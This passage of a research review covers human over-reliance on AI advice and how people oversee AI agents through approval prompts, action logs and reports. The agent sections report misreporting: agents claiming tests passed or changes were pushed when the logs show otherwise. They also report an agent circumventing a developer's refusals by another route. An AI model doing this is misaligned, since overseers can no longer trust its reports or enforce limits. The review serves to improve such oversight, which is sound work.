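| Experience | Licensed specialists | 72 experts and 156 others | Members of the public |
| Decisions per person | 20, with no time limit | About 13 | 8, with five minutes each |
| Standard for a right answer | Published diagnosis | Judgement of four experts | Verdict of professional fact-checkers |
| What a reader can check the reasons against | Scan, case description and medical knowledge | The proposal and personal judgement | Two documents on the same screen |
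| Effect of reasons on rejecting wrong advice | No clear change | Fewer wrong "fail" recommendations rejected | No clear change |

Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference, because the reasons influenced MIT Solve's experts about as much as the other screeners. The kind of expertise may matter more. A radiologist can check the claim that a scan shows a liver tumour by looking at the scan, whereas an experienced assessor of social ventures can disagree with the claim that an idea is unoriginal but has no comparable evidence to settle the question.

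In the working paper's abstract, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025), the researchers attribute the screeners' reliance on AI to the mental load of rapid screening. Reading a whole application is more work than reading 55 words. But the experiment compared kinds of advice, not amounts of work, so it can't show that a lighter load would have made the screeners more critical.

The MIT Solve screening task has no definite right answer, which makes the task harder and its results harder to interpret. When a screener rejected a proposal that the panel liked, the AI may have misled the screener, or two reasonable people may have disagreed, in which case the rejection wasn't necessarily a mistake. This uncertainty applies to every condition, so it doesn't easily explain why reasons led to more of these rejections than bare recommendations did.

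Whether readers could check the reasons explains more of the pattern. In the first version of the MIT Solve paper, reasons made no clear difference on objective criteria and increased agreement on subjective ones. To take an invented example, if GPT-4 wrote that a proposal had no working prototype, a screener could look for one in the application, but if it wrote that the idea lacked ambition, the screener could only decide whether that sounded convincing. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer, although screeners may not have checked the objective reasons.

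The papers' conclusions also conflict more than their results do. Neither experiment shows that written reasons led people to reject more wrong advice. In the radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues recorded higher accuracy mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Lane and colleagues kept the recommendations the same with and without written reasons. Spitzer and colleagues could have done this too by having GPT-4 reason step by step for every doctor and hiding the reasoning from half of them.

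According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest that reasons might still be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an organisation may want people to reject more cases. That would suit an organisation that cares much more about missed fraud than about false accusations. But if reasons only make people more willing to reject, the organisation could get the same result by setting the software to flag more cases, without giving anyone a misleading argument.

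They also suggest showing reasons both for and against a proposal, so that people can weigh a fluent objection against the reasons in favor. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides rejected slightly more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but the difference could be due to chance.

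## Slower procedures: advice after a first judgement and forced checks

If people accept an AI's explanations without checking them, an organisation can change the procedure instead of the explanations. In medicine, checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative interrupt doctors before they settle on a first impression. Psychologists call such devices "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether these devices would also make people think before accepting an AI's advice.

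### Three ways to hold back the advice

The task again involved photographs of meals. The 199 participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to remove, and then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and was right about which ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared four possible replacements. When it was wrong, the main source of carbohydrates was missing from its list, so people could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

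Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others got the same advice and explanation under one of three forcing procedures:

- on request, by clicking a button
- after a 30-second wait, while a message said that the AI was processing the image
- after choosing an answer alone, which they could then change

These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing procedures |
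|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on this choice. But even with forcing, people who received wrong advice did much worse than people who had no advice. On the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a first judgement works better than a 30-second wait.

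Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because lower accuracy when the advice was good offset the gains when it was bad. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing.

Participants found the forcing procedures more complex. Across all the designs, they handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people in the upper half of this scale. The rise in the lower half, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. But only the upper half trusted and liked the system significantly less with forcing, so a company that surveyed its users might drop the procedure because of complaints from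 the people it helped most.

Forcing procedures do not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three such procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Advice only after a disagreement

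*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of advice in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. None of the procedures clearly changed overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately.

In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's advice, and they asked for it on 27% of the face pairs. They did slightly worse than with automatic advice when the AI was right, and not clearly better when it was wrong. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could ask how similar it rated the faces. They tended to ask when they doubted the verdict, and then followed it less, whether it was right or wrong.

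In the third experiment, 86 people first judged each pair on their own and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. The rates below are calculated from the published breakdown of decisions.

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 94% | 96% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 72% | 62% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

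Kokje and colleagues conclude that later advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The totals from this experiment do not fit that conclusion. With later advice, people rejected correct AI verdicts in 4.0% of all decisions, compared with 5.6% when everyone saw the advice at the start, so under-reliance fell. They followed a wrong verdict they had seen in 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1%, which is the reduction in over-reliance. But in another 1.9%, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no warning appeared. In total, 2.8% of decisions matched a wrong verdict, compared with 2.1% when the advice came at the start.

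When there are only two possible answers, this procedure can't help anyone catch an AI error. If the AI is wrong and the person disagrees, the person must be right, so switching can only replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants' first judgements were right for 74% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, and seeing the AI's answer reduced this to 62%. The procedure does work well for correcting people's own mistakes. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and only 16% when it was wrong.

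If a border officer and an AI both mistake an impostor for the passport holder, they will agree and the impostor will get through. A second officer judging separately might notice the mistake. Agreement may also make people overconfident. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations for sorting patients more when they matched the psychologists' own judgement.

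Explanations can have mixed effects even when people judge before seeing the AI's advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices and recorded when they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations directly reduced these switches. They also made people consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more switches. The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, so it provides weaker evidence that the beliefs caused the switches.

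### What happens under a deadline

A first judgement takes time, and some operators have little of it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured that time with a puzzle in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. The screen listed each patient's symptoms and the rules for treating them. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker but acceptable one scored 0.5, and the AI alone averaged 0.70. The AI gave a reason that people could check against the rules.

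In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a timer that allowed 60 seconds per patient and turned red when time ran out. It added 20 seconds for reconsidering after advice. Over-reliance here includes following the AI's recommendation of an acceptable medicine when a better one existed.

| | Average score | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
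| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, seeing the advice first and answering first gave similar results on all three measures. With a timer, answering first reduced over-reliance by 15 percentage points but took 14 seconds longer per patient, and the scores did not clearly differ. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes and score 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 patients and score 17. Showing the advice first is better if every untreated patient is a loss, but not if patients can wait and a wrong medicine could kill them.

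In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept working fast without it. An organisation that relaxes its deadlines may therefore not get careful checking back immediately.

Time spent on a case is a poor measure of checking. Swaroop and colleagues cite a clinical annotation study by Levy and colleagues in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. They also cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people working with medical images took about the same time whether they saw the advice before or after making their own judgement.

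### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Delaying a recommendation still leaves people with one answer to accept or reject. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) illustrates this with two friends, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, a forcing procedure only makes Bluster pause before speaking, because the explanation still supports only the machine's choice.

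Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which works like Prudence. In the paper's example, a program narrows the possible diagnoses for a skin lesion from seven to three, without saying which is most likely. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program lists the evidence for it, including the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, including the lesion's asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can then do the same for the other two. This should make people less likely to fix on one answer and look only for evidence that supports it.

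Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system by calculating a "weight of evidence". For a hypothesis h and an observed feature x, it is

weight = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The fraction compares how common the feature is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of expensive houses and 15% of others are very well built. Good construction then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. If 10% of expensive houses and 30% of others are old, age has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.1. If the two features are independent, the weights add up to about 0.3. If a third of all houses are expensive, an old, well-built house then has a 40% chance of being expensive. Listing only the favourable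 features would have made a high price seem much more likely.

Participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for all three possibilities, without a recommendation, made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They over-relied less but under-relied slightly more. They also under-relied less than people who saw only the evidence behind a hidden recommendation, which suggests that seeing the alternatives helped.

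The evidence still comes from the same model, though. When the three prices are equally common to begin with, the price with the highest total weight is the model's prediction, so a user who adds up the weights arrives at its recommendation.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. One group could click to see evidence for and against, but did not engage with it much. Le and colleagues had used only six characteristics and displayed some of the evidence automatically, so the benefit may depend on how much work people must do to get the evidence. Miller had already conceded that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence.

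In the most recent test, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

Recommendations made people readier to say that the theme was present, while evidence alone did not. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and compare it to a forensic analyst needing less proof to name a suspect. Their c measures how ready people were to report a theme, not how ready they were to accept advice, so the result doesn't show that people caught fewer AI errors. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so becoming less cautious could be an improvement where a miss is as bad as a false alarm, though not when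 the result is an accusation.

Miller intended evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions by people with time to explore the options, and accepted that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. An operator who handles hundreds of recommendations in a shift needs a different way to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

### The price of catching one more error

Suppose an operator receives 400 recommendations in a shift, 5% of them wrong, and each explanation takes an extra 15 seconds to read. Reading all the explanations takes 100 minutes. If this raises the share of wrong recommendations the operator rejects from 50% to 60%, the operator catches 12 of the 20 errors instead of 10, so each additional catch takes 50 minutes of reading.

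The operator may also reject more good advice, which has a cost of its own. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, r the rise in the correct rejection rate, and g the rise in the share of good advice rejected. Let t be the extra minutes per recommendation. L is what it is worth to catch an error, and K is what it costs to reject good advice, both expressed in minutes of work. Reading the explanations is worthwhile if

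e × r × L > t + (1 − e) × g × K

The left side is the average benefit per recommendation, and the right side is the reading time plus the cost of additional wrong rejections. In the example, e is 0.05, r is 0.10 and t is 0.25, so the condition becomes L > 50 + 190gK. If rejecting good advice wastes 10 minutes, the results are as follows:

| Change in good advice rejected | Good recommendations affected per shift | Catching an error must be worth at least |
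|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 50 minutes |
| 1 percentage point more | 3.8 | 69 minutes |
| 5 percentage points more | 19 | 145 minutes |
| 5 percentage points less | 19 | Nothing |

In the last row, the operator accepts 19 more good recommendations, which saves 190 minutes, more than the time spent reading the explanations. The students controlling uncrewed vehicles improved by this much when they saw how the advice was calculated. An organisation can therefore have a good reason to show explanations even if they don't help anyone catch errors.

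Each additional error caught takes more reading time as the system improves. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, there would be four errors in the shift, and reading every explanation would catch an average of 0.4 more of them, which is 250 minutes of reading per additional error caught. According to the cost-benefit account of the maze experiments, operators would also stop checking, although an organisation can require checks that they would find pointless.

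The formula also works for forcing procedures. People who gave their own answer first under a deadline took 14 seconds longer and over-relied 15 percentage points less. If operators did the same, they would catch three more errors per shift, and each would take about 31 minutes of extra time. If a procedure showed advice only after a disagreement, operators might catch fewer errors than before, in which case no value of L would justify it as an error check.

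### Reviewing only the riskiest tenth

Buçinca et al. and Swaroop et al. both suggest slowing people down only where it is likely to help. Suppose the operator reads explanations only for the 40 riskiest recommendations, which takes 10 minutes. If half of the errors are among them, the same 10-point improvement catches one more error. Reading every explanation would catch two more, but would take five times as long per additional error caught.

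The operator could instead spend all 100 minutes on those 40 cases. That allows two and a half minutes for each, enough to make a first judgement and look at the original data. Suppose this full review catches 90% of the errors in those cases, and the operator still catches half of the errors in the rest.

| Share of the 20 errors in the reviewed tenth | Errors caught in the whole shift | Minutes per additional catch |
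|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 10.8 | 125 |
| 25% | 12.0 | 50 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 25 |
| 80% | 16.4 | 16 |

With these numbers, fully reviewing a tenth of the cases is better than reading every explanation only if that tenth contains more than a quarter of the errors. The AI's confidence may be enough to select those cases, since it identified nearly all the errors in the reviews Bansal and colleagues used. But a program that has missed the rain on a vehicle's path may be fully confident in its advice, so some errors will go unreviewed.

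A recommendation that is less likely to be wrong can still be riskier if an error would waste more time. Suppose one recommendation has a 2% chance of an error that would waste 1,000 minutes, and another has a 30% chance of an error that would waste 10. If full review raises the chance of catching an error by 40 percentage points, it saves an average of 8 minutes on the first and 1.2 on the second. Each review takes 2.5 minutes, so only reviewing the first saves more time than it takes.

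Selective review can also make people less careful with everything else. The vehicle operators rejected wrong advice less often when it came with higher confidence. Without a timer, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study relied more on immediate advice when they received it for only some puzzles than when they received it for all of them. If the operator caught 40% of the errors in the other 360 cases instead of 50%, they would miss one more of the ten errors there, which would cancel the entire gain from reading 40 explanations.

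It may help to choose which people, as well as which cases, get a slower procedure. Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behaviour in the first half of a session to predict who would over-rely on the AI in the second. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised these people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while the others gained little. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test. To identify over-reliers in real work, managers would need to plant errors or check later outcomes.

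The organisation must also check a random sample of the 360 cases outside the riskiest tenth to learn how many errors its selection misses. If half of the 20 errors are among these cases, a sample of 36 would contain one on average, so a reliable estimate would take many shifts.

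## Supervising AI agents: reading the record of what an agent did

An operator can pick out the riskiest recommendations for review only if they arrive one at a time. An AI agent instead takes dozens of interdependent actions to complete a task, such as fixing a program or comparing ticket prices. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, agreeing a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

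An agent works in many steps, so there is no single output to explain. It may misread a price on one page, copy the figure into a table and calculate a saving from it. The saving is then wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested feature-based explanations on agents. These could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with failure across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Records of the agents' actions were more useful for that. Agents were 2.7 times as likely to have lost track of the state of the task in failed runs as in successful ones.

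Small error rates also compound over many actions. If each action is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of a correct result after 59 actions, a typical number for a coding session, is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Longer tasks also produce longer records. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) found that some records, together with the instructions for summarising them, exceeded 250,000 tokens (word fragments), about as much text as two novels.

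### Requests for approval

Many agents ask permission before they act. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company changed the default on most of its subscription plans to a mode that screens commands automatically. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests.

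That figure doesn't show how many requests people read. If 3% of requests deserved refusal and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%. The website Hyrax describes a more informative test from the same announcement. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The vehicle operators, by comparison, rejected more than 70% of wrong advice.

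Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. This figure means little without the share of safe commands blocked, because a program that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product. The testers' low rate is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on approval requests as a safeguard.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax takes this as a sign that they read plans carefully but approve single commands without much scrutiny. That may be true, but users also reject plans because they wanted something else, so a larger share of plans than of commands probably deserves rejection.

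An agent's requests for approval often give people little to check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show only the raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports examined there. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had given them too little information. Some reports fell into both groups.

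A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the developer could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The same study warns that people may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing deadlines. A tool that learned from those approvals to ask less often could therefore be responding to fatigue or time pressure rather than trust.

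People who approve everything may still be supervising the agent carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each command to watching the work as a whole.

Another option is to ask people only about actions that are hard to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Asking only about those would produce about one request every five sessions, few enough that people might read them. But it would miss harmful code inside an ordinary-looking script. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*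 (2026) adds that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which their oversight matters most.

### Three studies of a browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's finished work. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its actions in a trace with step descriptions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology firm who were familiar with AI agents.

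In the first study, participants asked the agent to do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

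The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right figure. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. Reading that trace more carefully would not have helped, because it included the agent's own descriptions.

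The second study compared three shorter displays of an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed, for example that a family buying a museum membership wanted no guest passes.

| Display | Wrong answers caught (of 23) | Right answers accepted (of 12) | Average time per task |
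|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 | 11 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 | 10 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 | 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number, and a flowchart shows the order much more clearly than the number.

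For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
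|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers with the new display. They caught 13 of the 24 errors with either display. With so few cases, the new display could have raised or lowered the true rate of catching errors by more than 20 percentage points without the study detecting it. The reduction of 41 seconds per error caught is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes zero.

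The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again. The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace contained a claim that it was, even a false one, so the marks, like the graphs in the vehicle experiments, could repeat the mistake they were supposed to help people find.

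The participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. In everyday use, people would probably make less effort, since redoing the task defeats the purpose of having an agent.

### Taking part in each step

People might catch more errors if they saw each step before the agent built on it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested this with Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the change and shows the formula and the cells involved. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each cell. The user can also correct just the current step, and Pista redoes the steps that depend on it.

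In the main test, 16 people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants described the steps in more detail when they used Pista. Several said it drew their attention to problems they would otherwise have missed, and one said the answer would have been zero if they had not gone back to look.

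Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part exposed errors that a later review would have missed. Their evidence for this is weak. Participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but the paper reports no significance test. The count includes problems that the software pointed out. It also can't be used to calculate a correct rejection rate, because it doesn't show how many problems participants missed. Participants completed about the same share of the requirements with Pista (53%) as without it (50%).

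Trust may reduce the benefit. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Pausing at every important step could also cause the same fatigue as approval requests if a task had 60 such steps instead of a handful.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the strategy affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. This suggests that an organisation should choose a form of supervision partly for the harmful actions it prevents, and not rely on people to correct the rest.

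### Tests that miss the defect

People can make an effort to check a result and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

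One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not understand what the evidence meant. The biggest obstacle was therefore that nobody had run the right test, so even a complete record of the agent's work would not have included the result.

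People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. More skilled programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the finding needs a larger test.

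### What agents leave out of their reports

Developers often see the agent's final report first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the agents' stated plans and with the action log. The log is the most reliable of the three because the software running the agent, rather than the agent itself, records each action automatically.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. When another language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered about a fifth of them. These figures make the reports look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so an honest "I updated all twelve files" would count as leaving out eleven. A useful report has to be short, so the share of actions it mentions matters less than whether it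 includes the ones that would change the reader's decision.

The comparison with the plans is more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

where a match means the same types of action in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and download an update, but never does the download. If it reports all three, the whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is one-third. The median was zero, but drift tended to be higher in sessions where the agent had departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55).

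Part of that correlation may be built into the method. If a log contains only one type of action, it will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises the measured departure and the drift together. The categories are also broad, so running a test and searching through test files can both count as "execute". The result is a good reason to check reports against the log when an agent has departed from its plan, but it does not show how often reports are false.

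One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had 99 claims checked by hand against the logs, and the logs supported only 36. These 99 were claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share of all claims that the logs support is probably higher.

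A language model that checked the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63 that the human check had found unsupported, so it correctly rejected only 41% of them. Giving the log to another model is not yet a safe replacement for having a person read it.

### A failed test missing from the summary

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the way a billing program handles refunds. This invented log shows what happened:

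| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the billing file | Opened |
| 2 | Change the refund calculation | Saved |
| 3 | Run all tests | **41 passed, 1 failed: partial refund** |
| 4 | Search the test files for "refund" | 6 matches |
| 5 | Commit the change | Saved to the project's history |

The agent then reports, "I corrected the refund calculation, reviewed the refund tests and committed the change." A developer would probably conclude that the tests had passed. Each claim matches something in the log, so checking them one by one might not reveal the problem. Step 3 reveals it immediately if the developer also sees that the agent never ran the tests again.

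An approval request at step 5 that showed only the command to commit the change would not have helped the developer much. Adding "last test run: 1 failed" would have let the developer reject the change in a couple of seconds. By the break-even calculation for reading explanations, that line is worth including because it takes almost no time to read and can prevent a serious error.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend something similar. An interface could link each claimed outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. In this example, software could find the failed test without AI and block the commit, rather than rely on the developer to notice a warning. People would still need to find defects that no test covers, like the missing refunds in *Looks Fine to Me*.

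### Explanations written from the log

For longer records, Vineis and colleagues built a program that writes an explanation from the log. It divides the task into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled and whether the log contains evidence that it was. In the billing example, the agent committed the change as if the tests had passed, but the log contains no evidence that they did. The program should therefore label that requirement "ungrounded".

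The researchers tested the program on agents that answered questions by searching the web and using other tools. For comparison, they gave the same records directly to a language model and asked for an explanation. Human evaluators judged 46% of these direct explanations unfaithful to the record. In 99 of 548 runs, the model failed to produce a direct explanation within 20 attempts, mainly on long and complicated records. The evaluators rated all 32 explanations from the program as at least partly faithful.

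The human evaluation covered only 12 questions. The model was also small and inexpensive, so a stronger one might do better when given the record directly. The program also counts the agent's own statements as evidence. If the agent had written "the tests now pass" in its notes, the program could have labelled the requirement "self-grounded" and treated it as consistent. Only the test's output should count as evidence when the goal is to catch errors. Vineis and colleagues did not test whether their explanations helped anyone catch a mistake.

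Reviewers also can't tell from a log why an agent acted as it did, and the reasoning the agent writes out as it works may not reflect its actual reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and its result, so that reviewers can see any mismatch. In the billing example, this record would show that the agent said it would fix the failing test and then only searched for it. It would not show whether the agent overlooked the failure or left it out of the report for some other reason. The developer can reject the change without knowing which, but the people responsible for the agent need to find out.
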